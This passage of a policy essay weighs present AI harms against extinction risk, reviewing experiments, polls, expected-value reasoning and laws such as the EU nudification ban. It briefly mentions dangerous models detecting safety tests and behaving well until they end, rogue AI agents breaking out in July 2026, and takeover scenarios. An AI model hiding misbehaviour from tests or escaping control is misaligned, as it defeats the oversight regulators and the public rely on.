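They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in investment. On the second effect, they accept that executives are prominent and that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms. But executives in other industries lobbied for self-regulation long before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

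Their evidence on the third effect is thin. In February 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called "unacceptable". This shows that a company will deal with a present harm that embarrasses it, but the same company could still prefer politicians to talk about the distant future.

Their case is stronger on legislation. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But a vetoed bill can take up as much of a legislature's time as a signed one, so the veto doesn't show that the debate took no time away from present harms.

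The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other, but it doesn't always. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, someone worried about bias might require developers to remove prejudiced text from their training data, while someone worried about a takeover might think this would achieve nothing.

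### Did present harms lose attention after 2023?

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on evidence that Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, collected in late 2023. Interest in extinction risk had jumped that spring, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause and Hinton left Google. Grunewald looked for signs that attention to present harms had then fallen.

There were few signs in policy that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The best evidence that attention had shifted was the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The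 organisers had said that other international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation.

Google searches for well-known critics of present harms and their organisations mostly stayed level or rose after the spring. Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to estimate whether searches about existential risk affected the other searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model accounted for general interest in AI but made the strong assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search.

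Funding also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timeline. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities that spring might not yet have affected these commitments.

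This evidence makes it hard to believe that talk of extinction caused interest in present harms to collapse. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because ChatGPT had increased interest in almost every AI topic. For example, if attention to bias doubled but would have tripled without talk of extinction, then that talk did draw attention away from bias.

Newer counts cover far more material but have the same problem. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed or enacted American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, using an AI model to record which of 24 risks each document covered and in how much detail. Security and robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual conditions) came up more often than most social and economic harms, so critics have some reason to say that officials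 neglect these harms. But the documents also rarely discussed the risks of many AI agents interacting, which is what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

Hung and colleagues warn that a rarely mentioned risk may still be well regulated, because their collection mostly leaves out general laws. For instance, an employer who discriminates with AI may already be breaking an ordinary discrimination law, so Congress has less need to write a new one. They also report totals for the whole six years, so a test for distraction would have to split the totals by date and check whether coverage of present harms slowed as coverage of loss of control grew.

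Extinction gets less news coverage than complaints about reporters suggest. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list every negative effect of AI that the articles reported, 47,731 in all, and sorted these into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental risks.

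The ranking gave a front-page headline the same weight as a remark in the last paragraph, so it could understate how prominent extinction was. Allaham and colleagues also could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. Still, journalists were clearly not writing only about extinction.

### Three experiments on the distraction argument

Counts like these cannot separate the effect of warnings about extinction from everything else that happened in the same months, but an experiment can, because researchers decide at random who sees the warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered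 all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group on existential risks, one on immediate risks and one on the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control group, read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

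Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about *likelihood*, the chance that a harm would happen within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. The third experiment used all three measures.

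The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. β is the estimated change in points on the answer scale. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce a result that large, after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

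| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | β | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
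| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nearly all the ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, though only one increase was statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from those risks, the ratings should have fallen.

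The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. As the distraction argument predicts, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, perhaps because lost jobs seem less terrible beside the end of humanity. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall, and its result is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated all the statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the second experiment, they rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

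Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but the title of their paper goes further. The two impact results average a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance or a real but very small effect.

A bigger limitation is that rating scales don't force anyone to choose. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but the distraction argument is mainly about people who have to divide limited time and money, such as legislators, funders and editors. Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, who read a few headlines once and answered straight away. Years of such headlines might affect people differently, and legislators also hear from lobbyists, staff and constituents. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is modest about the result, saying that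 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### What the public worries about

In the third experiment, people considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones and AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. Polls in 2026 seem at first to show something different. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In March, an earlier release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had found that about as many, 7 in 10, thought AI would cut jobs.

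Some of the difference may be a real change of opinion. The September poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and AI had become much more capable since 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

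The questions also measure different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could rate it as unlikely and still be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, treats the 73% as people who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That seems right, but it doesn't mean they expect extinction. Of 3,008 registered voters asked about that directly in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

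Quinnipiac's September poll also asked which worried people more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. These options are close to Hinton's own distinction between misuse and takeover. They don't separate present harms from future ones, since someone worried about misuse may be thinking of an engineered virus, and the question left out bias and lost jobs.

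| What the poll asked | Who asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat |
| More concerned about people using AI to do harm, or about autonomous agents? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | Jain, May and June 2026 | 27% yes |
| Is AI one of your two most important issues? | Jain, May and June 2026 | 6% yes |

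In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did put AI among them. Warnings about extinction had evidently not come to dominate these voters' political priorities, so they probably hadn't displaced many other concerns. They also hadn't produced the public pressure for action that Hinton wants. But the poll predates the July breakouts, and voters may have answered differently afterwards.

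How pollsters recruit participants also matters. Roser compares only surveys that choose people at random, and leaves out panels that anyone can join. In one poll of an open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, so their finding that people rate existential risks lower is a less reliable description of the public. Their test of distraction is less affected, because all four groups came from the same website and differed only in what they had read.

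Worries about AI's present harms and about extinction seem to go together. A Pew report that Roser cites found Democrats more worried than Republicans about AI and jobs by 2026, and YouGov's figures show concern about extinction growing among liberals. People who come to distrust AI, or the companies that make it, may become more worried about all of its effects. The polls can't show that one worry causes the other, but they give no sign that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

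Some policies people favour would also deal with both dangers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Such standards could cover both fraud and loss of control, depending on who wrote them.

### How to find out whether legislatures trade one danger for the other

The distraction argument matters most in legislatures, which have limited time for hearings and votes. A researcher could record whether each hearing, bill and vote on AI since 2021 dealt with present harms, loss of control or both. Hearings and votes would be better evidence than the number of bills, because a member can introduce a bill without anyone spending time on it. Budgets would help too, particularly those of agencies that enforce laws against fraud and discrimination.

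The share of time that each danger receives could easily mislead. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on present harms and none on loss of control one year, then twelve on present harms and eight on loss of control the next. The share for present harms has dropped from 100% to 60%, but the committee has held two more hearings on them. The distraction argument is right only if the committee would have held more than twelve hearings on present harms in the second year had nobody mentioned loss of control.

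A researcher could estimate what the committee would have done by comparing legislatures before and after a sudden event. The July 2026 breakouts drew attention to loss of control without changing how biased hiring software was. If state legislatures that took up the breakouts then held fewer hearings on bias, and similar states that ignored the breakouts did not, that would be good evidence of distraction. If hearings on bias held steady in both groups, the time spent on the breakouts must have come from other business. The researcher would therefore also need records of business unrelated to AI, since Richards and colleagues feared that problems such as climate change would get less attention.

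Researchers could also track whether individual legislators who took up extinction risk dropped their earlier bills on bias or deepfakes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, but local officials don't write national laws. A similar survey of members of Congress and their staff could add what official records leave out by asking how many hours they had spent on each danger in the past month and what they had put aside to do so.

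## How to weigh frequent harms against an uncertain catastrophe

A legislature with limited time and money has to decide how much to spend on harms that happen every day and how much on a catastrophe that may never happen. Such comparisons usually rely on *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths, the same as 100 certain deaths.

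### A worked example

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. All the figures here are invented. Programme A addresses a present harm and prevents 2,000 deaths a year for ten years, or 20,000 in all. Programme B addresses an event that could happen at some point in the same ten years and would kill all 8 billion people alive. It cuts the chance of that event by a relative 2%, so a chance of 10% would fall to 9.8%.

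Expected deaths prevented by B = chance of the event × share of that chance B removes × 8 billion

If the chance is 10%, B prevents 16 million expected deaths, 800 times as many as A. If the chance is 0.01%, B prevents 16,000 and A is the better choice. The two programmes are equal at 0.0125%, or one chance in 8,000. Someone who thought the 10% estimate was a hundred times too high would still choose B.

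Suppose everyone accepts the 10% but some people doubt that B works. B does worse than A if it removes less than 0.0025% of the risk, or one part in 40,000. A law can easily fail to meet even this very low standard. For example, a compulsory safety test achieves nothing if dangerous models detect the test and behave well until it is over. The table shows how B's result changes with the size of the risk and the share of it that B removes. A prevents 20,000 deaths in every case.

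| Chance of the event | B removes 2% of it | B removes 0.1% | B removes 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,000,000 | 800,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 1,600,000 | 80,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.0125% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 16,000 | 800 | 20 |

Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a tenfold disagreement about how well the policy works matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about how likely the catastrophe is. The policy could even increase the risk. If B drove research to a more careless country and so raised a 10% chance of catastrophe by 0.01% of its value, it would cause 80,000 expected deaths.

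The government would also find it much harder to tell whether B worked than whether A did. It can count the deaths from A's harm before and after, but people would probably survive the decade whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or 9.8%, so their survival would be almost no evidence about B. The government would have to judge B by earlier steps, such as whether its tests catch agents that misbehave and whether companies obey its rules.

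### An economist's estimate

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes this calculation more realistically. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years. He also assumes that money could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even when counting only people alive today.

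When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Under his main assumptions, the best amount would also fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective. Nobody has measured how effective it would be, so Jones tried almost the whole range of possible values. His result is a good reason to find out what works, but it can't justify a particular budget.

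Replying to Jones in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more but doubts that governments will. She finds that US spending on deflecting asteroids, even allowing for how unlikely an impact is, implies that an American life is worth only about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would use. Improbability, the reason Richards and colleagues gave, therefore only partly explains the low spending.

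She suggests that people may not see extinction as simply the sum of individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. A country that pays for protection also protects countries that pay nothing. With AI, those other countries might also speed up their own development while the first one holds back, which would make its policy less effective. Engineers know how to deflect an asteroid, and NASA changed the path of a harmless one in 2022, but they have no such well-defined method for preventing an AI catastrophe.

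### What the sum leaves out

In an expected-value calculation, 8 billion deaths are 400,000 times as bad as 20,000. But people who survive a smaller disaster can learn from it and change their laws, and extinction would leave nobody to do so. International environmental law deals with irreversible harm through the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and cites its use in 1990s climate negotiations by small island states, which said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Irreversibility is also a reason to prefer measures that a government can undo if the fear proves mistaken.

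The sum also doesn't account for who gets hurt. B would protect everybody, while A might mainly help people who are already worse off, such as the black patients whom hospital software passed over for extra care. Someone who wants to help them first could count their deaths more heavily, but at a 10% chance of catastrophe, each death that A prevents would have to count 800 times as much to make the programmes equal. The sum leaves out harms other than death, such as a wrongly refused parole or a sexual deepfake.

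The formula also gives an equally exact answer whether the probability comes from records or a hunch. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. If those figures applied to the ten years of the invented example, B would prevent 4.8 million expected deaths at 3% or about 600,000 at 0.38%, more than A in either case. But a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures close to zero, which could put A ahead.

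Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always exactly right about the odds and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the first is better. The choice between A and B depends on whether the chance is above or below 0.0125%, which no track record could show.

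### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, people who invent frightening stories can control what everyone else does. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. Even if you think the threat has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so minimizing expected deaths means handing over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's wager, this argument works with a finite loss, if it is large enough. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and Nick Bostrom in 2009.

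The invented example avoids the problem because it counts only the 8 billion people alive today, so B loses whenever the chance is small enough. Counting everyone who might live in the future would bring the problem back. Bostrom has estimated that civilisation might one day support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) recounts that, on this estimate, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people.

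*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a less demanding rule, *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of benefit and more likely to reach at least one level. Someone who follows this rule does not have to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

Ignoring every small chance of catastrophe would also be a mistake. Scientists at the particle-physics laboratory CERN once argued that an experiment was safe enough because the chance of disaster was small, or at worst similar to that of natural extinction. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes such arguments as naive and likely to meet much stronger resistance today.

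### Does a worse outcome need less evidence?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that people who dismiss extinction by AI have forgotten a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to the 2023 *Nature* editorial on AI doomsday.

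Institutions already require more or less evidence depending on how harmful a mistake would be. Hospitals treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is a serious injustice. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a danger to all of humanity would be far worse than wrongly investigating it, so those who want to dismiss the danger bear the heavier burden of proof.

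His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Their managers first recommended a delay, then gave way to pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests a limit of roughly one in 10 million, which is about the rate of serious accidents per airline flight and a millionth of Hinton's 10%.

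Price expects critics to object that the engineers had real evidence, while AI forecasters have only guesses. He replies that the engineers had no large trials either, and that rough expert judgement is unavoidable because doing nothing is also a choice. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but thinks it doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

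Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong reply to that last point. They argue that the experts' probabilities deserve no authority. Nobody would prepare for an alien landing just because two people said it was 80% likely. A government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, especially when some would lose much more than others. Rules against publishing open models, for example, would greatly burden the people who use those models but hardly affect others.

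Price's argument for taking the danger seriously is stronger than the argument against it, but it does not settle what to do. Delaying *Challenger* until the weather warmed up would have required little sacrifice and would almost certainly have prevented that accident, whereas stopping AI research in one country would require far more and might not prevent anything. His rule can also count against a precaution. A government that tried to prevent a takeover by giving itself lasting power to watch everyone who used a powerful computer might create a tyranny that nobody could remove, and Price's rule would require people to take that possibility seriously too.

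The lower standard of evidence is therefore most useful for measures that impose little burden and also produce information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments can make evidence harder to get by insisting on it before they act. For instance, a company with no duty to report its accidents may keep them to itself.

### How present harms could lead to a catastrophe

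Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that preventing present harms often helps prevent a catastrophe too. They describe present AI as a *risk factor*, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to deal with one. The comparison of A with B leaves out this benefit because it assumes that preventing present harms has no effect on the risk of catastrophe.

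One of their examples starts with social media, where AI favors posts that make people angry because anger keeps them reading. Voters become more divided, and politicians then refuse to compromise and cannot pass laws on urgent problems. People who have stopped trusting their government may also ignore its advice on quarantine or vaccines, so a new epidemic would kill more of them. Rivalry between countries could do similar damage by taking money and attention away from other dangers and by tempting developers to skip safety work.

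This could change the hypothetical calculation considerably. If A also removed 0.0025% of a 10% chance of catastrophe, perhaps by restoring some trust in public institutions, it would prevent another 20,000 expected deaths and double its value. However, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace how the harms connect without measuring how strong the connections are. Many present harms may have almost no effect on the risk of extinction, but they still deserve attention because they hurt people.

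Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate present harms from existential risk in this way.

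She imagines a catastrophe in 2040 that does not require any single AI system to be superintelligent or seek power. By then, fake content has made it nearly impossible to know what is true, surveillance has destroyed trust, and machines have taken almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot work together because nobody believes what anyone else says, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

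Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. Covid-19 shows that a shock can spread around the world, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of what it disrupted recovered.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more damaging criticism that in Kasirzadeh's scenario each harm makes the others worse and hardly anything counteracts them. He finds the same gap in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which AI slowly replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. In reality, people who lose their jobs or their privacy organise, vote and protest. Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because resistance could correct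 the course of AI but could also lead to serious conflict, possibly before very advanced AI arrives.

The two kinds of catastrophe need different defences. For a sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For harm that builds up gradually, she recommends a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the banking system. A government that prepared only for a takeover could miss the slower danger.

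### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about which danger matters most may still want some of the same laws. In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest that the two sides borrow a method from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which parties agree on what to do and set aside their reasons. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Countries with very different beliefs adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

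Stix and Maas give disinformation as an example of common ground. People worried about elections want to limit it now, and people worried about superintelligence want the public to still be able to reason together in a crisis. They see similar overlap on military AI, on manipulation and surveillance, and on when researchers should hold back work that others could misuse. Brauner and Chan explain such overlaps by pointing to shared causes. The biased hospital software and a future system that escapes control could both result from engineers not knowing how to make AI do exactly what they intend, and from companies releasing it too soon for fear of their rivals. Independent audits could help with both.

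Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses. An agreement that leaves out the reasons for a policy can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has established what it depends on. A quick deal can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only that developers should act "responsibly", without committing anyone to anything.

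Some critics would not want the deal. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think a truce with such critics is perhaps unlikely. They would rather both sides used ordinary risk management, which deals with very different dangers at the same time. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while it plans to replace the polluting process its business depends on. But the company has one board to decide how to divide the budget, which is what the two sides in the AI debate are arguing about.

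Agreement on measures is least useful when those measures compete for the same money, staff or legislative time. Suppose both sides persuade a government to pay for 20 new inspectors to audit AI. Checking hiring software for bias takes people who know statistics and employment law, while testing whether AI agents can escape takes people who know how to break into computers. Each inspector hired for one job leaves one fewer for the other, and the agency can't decide how to divide them just by knowing that both sides support audits. A committee with time to finish only one of two bills before an election has the same problem, even if both sides support both bills.

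Expected value can still help if the agency compares what one more inspector would achieve in each area, rather than which danger is greater overall. The first five security inspectors might find most of the badly built test environments. A sixth might then prevent less harm than one more person checking hiring software, even if an AI takeover would be far worse than a biased hiring decision.

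## Laws against harmful uses

Hinton's request for regulations to stop people using AI "for bad things" describes a *use-based rule*, a law that forbids or limits a particular use of AI, whichever model someone uses for it. Such a law usually works in four steps:

1. Legislators name the forbidden use.
2. Someone notices that it has happened.
3. Investigators identify the offender, or a company that can stop the harm.
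4. A court or regulator imposes a penalty, or a platform removes the material.

Each step can fail. Legislators may define a harmful use so narrowly that offenders avoid the law with a small change, or so broadly that the law catches honest people. Victims may never learn what happened to them. The offender may be anonymous, or may live where no court will enforce the penalty.

### A cloned voice from abroad

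Suppose a young man posts a video online, and a criminal in another country clones his voice from it. The criminal phones the man's grandmother in Ohio and uses the cloned voice to beg for bail money, and she sends $9,000.

American law already covers fraud with cloned voices. The federal wire fraud statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to cheat someone out of money through a call or message that crosses a state or national border. The statute applies whether the voice came from software or a human impersonator. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission also confirmed that existing limits on automated calls cover AI voices. A new law against such fraud would therefore add little.

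The grandmother will probably discover the fraud when she next speaks to her grandson, but the money may have moved through several accounts by then. She may also be too embarrassed to report it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that EU law has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2026. These would not have warned her, because a fraudster will not label the call and a person listening on the phone cannot read a mark meant for software.

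If she does go to the police, the police have to find the caller, who may have faked the phone number and used someone else's bank account. They need records from companies in several countries, and each request can take months. Even if they get a name, the country where the suspect lives has to arrest him or her, and some countries never extradite their own citizens.

The bank has a better chance of helping her than the court does. The FBI and its partner banks froze more than half of the stolen money in the fraud cases they handled together in 2025. Governments can also give banks a reason to question odd payments. Since October 2024, Britain has made banks refund most victims of this kind of trick, up to £85,000, although the rule does not cover money sent abroad.

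### The EU's banned uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, counts eight bans that took effect in February 2025. They include bans on systems that read the emotions of employees or pupils, and on systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone.

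The EU's ban on "nudification" tools, introduced by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 2 December 2026. A year earlier, the chatbot Grok had gained picture-editing tools, and Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* describes the huge number of sexual fakes of women and girls that people then made and shared on the social network X. Authorities investigated X under existing laws before the EU outlawed nudification tools as well.

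Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the AI Act's new ban on selling, supplying or using an AI system that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first clause covers only realistic material depicting identifiable people, so it does not apply to a fake of an invented adult or to an obvious cartoon.

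Besides apps built to undress people, the ban covers any system that lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse of this kind, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), a body of the Council of Europe. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A company that offers a general image generator can therefore break the law even if it never intended this use. To that extent the ban is also a *developer duty*, a legal duty on the company that builds a model.

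The rules are looser for users. A business that runs someone else's image generator breaks the ban only if it does so to make the forbidden material. The AI Act also does not cover purely personal use, so national criminal law normally applies when a pupil at home makes a fake picture of a classmate.

Before the EU settled the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source developers who take sensible precautions should not be liable when others bypass them. The final wording partly meets this concern by requiring reasonable safeguards, but these must "reliably prevent" the material. A developer who publishes a model's weights could hardly promise that, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. The European Commission may clarify this in its guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a draft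 is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban was only one day old, so this figure is mainly useful as a baseline for later comparison. If the same sites are still accessible in a year, the size of the fine will probably not be the reason. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and a fine of 7% of turnover does little to deter owners whom regulators cannot find.

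### The Take It Down Act

The United States has concentrated on the publication of intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish such images without the consent of the people shown. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the law covers both real and synthetic images. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

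Platforms had another year to prepare, until 19 May 2026. They must now give people a way to report such images, and remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the duty covers websites, apps and other services where users post material. A platform that fails to comply can face a penalty of $53,088 for each violation.

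The removal duty avoids the hardest step in the fraud case, because nobody has to identify the person who posted the image. The victim only has to find it and report it to a company with a known address. But many people may have seen or saved the picture by then, and the victim has to make a separate request to every platform where it appears. A slightly cropped copy may also no longer count as identical. A platform with 48 hours to check a complaint may also delete a lawful photograph rather than risk a penalty.

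In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The number of letters doesn't show whether the warnings worked. The removal duty also fits these sites poorly because it applies only to images that someone has already published, so a site could honour every request and keep making new fakes for its customers. The EU's ban covers making the images, which is a better point to intervene if regulators can reach the site.

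### Uses that governments keep for themselves

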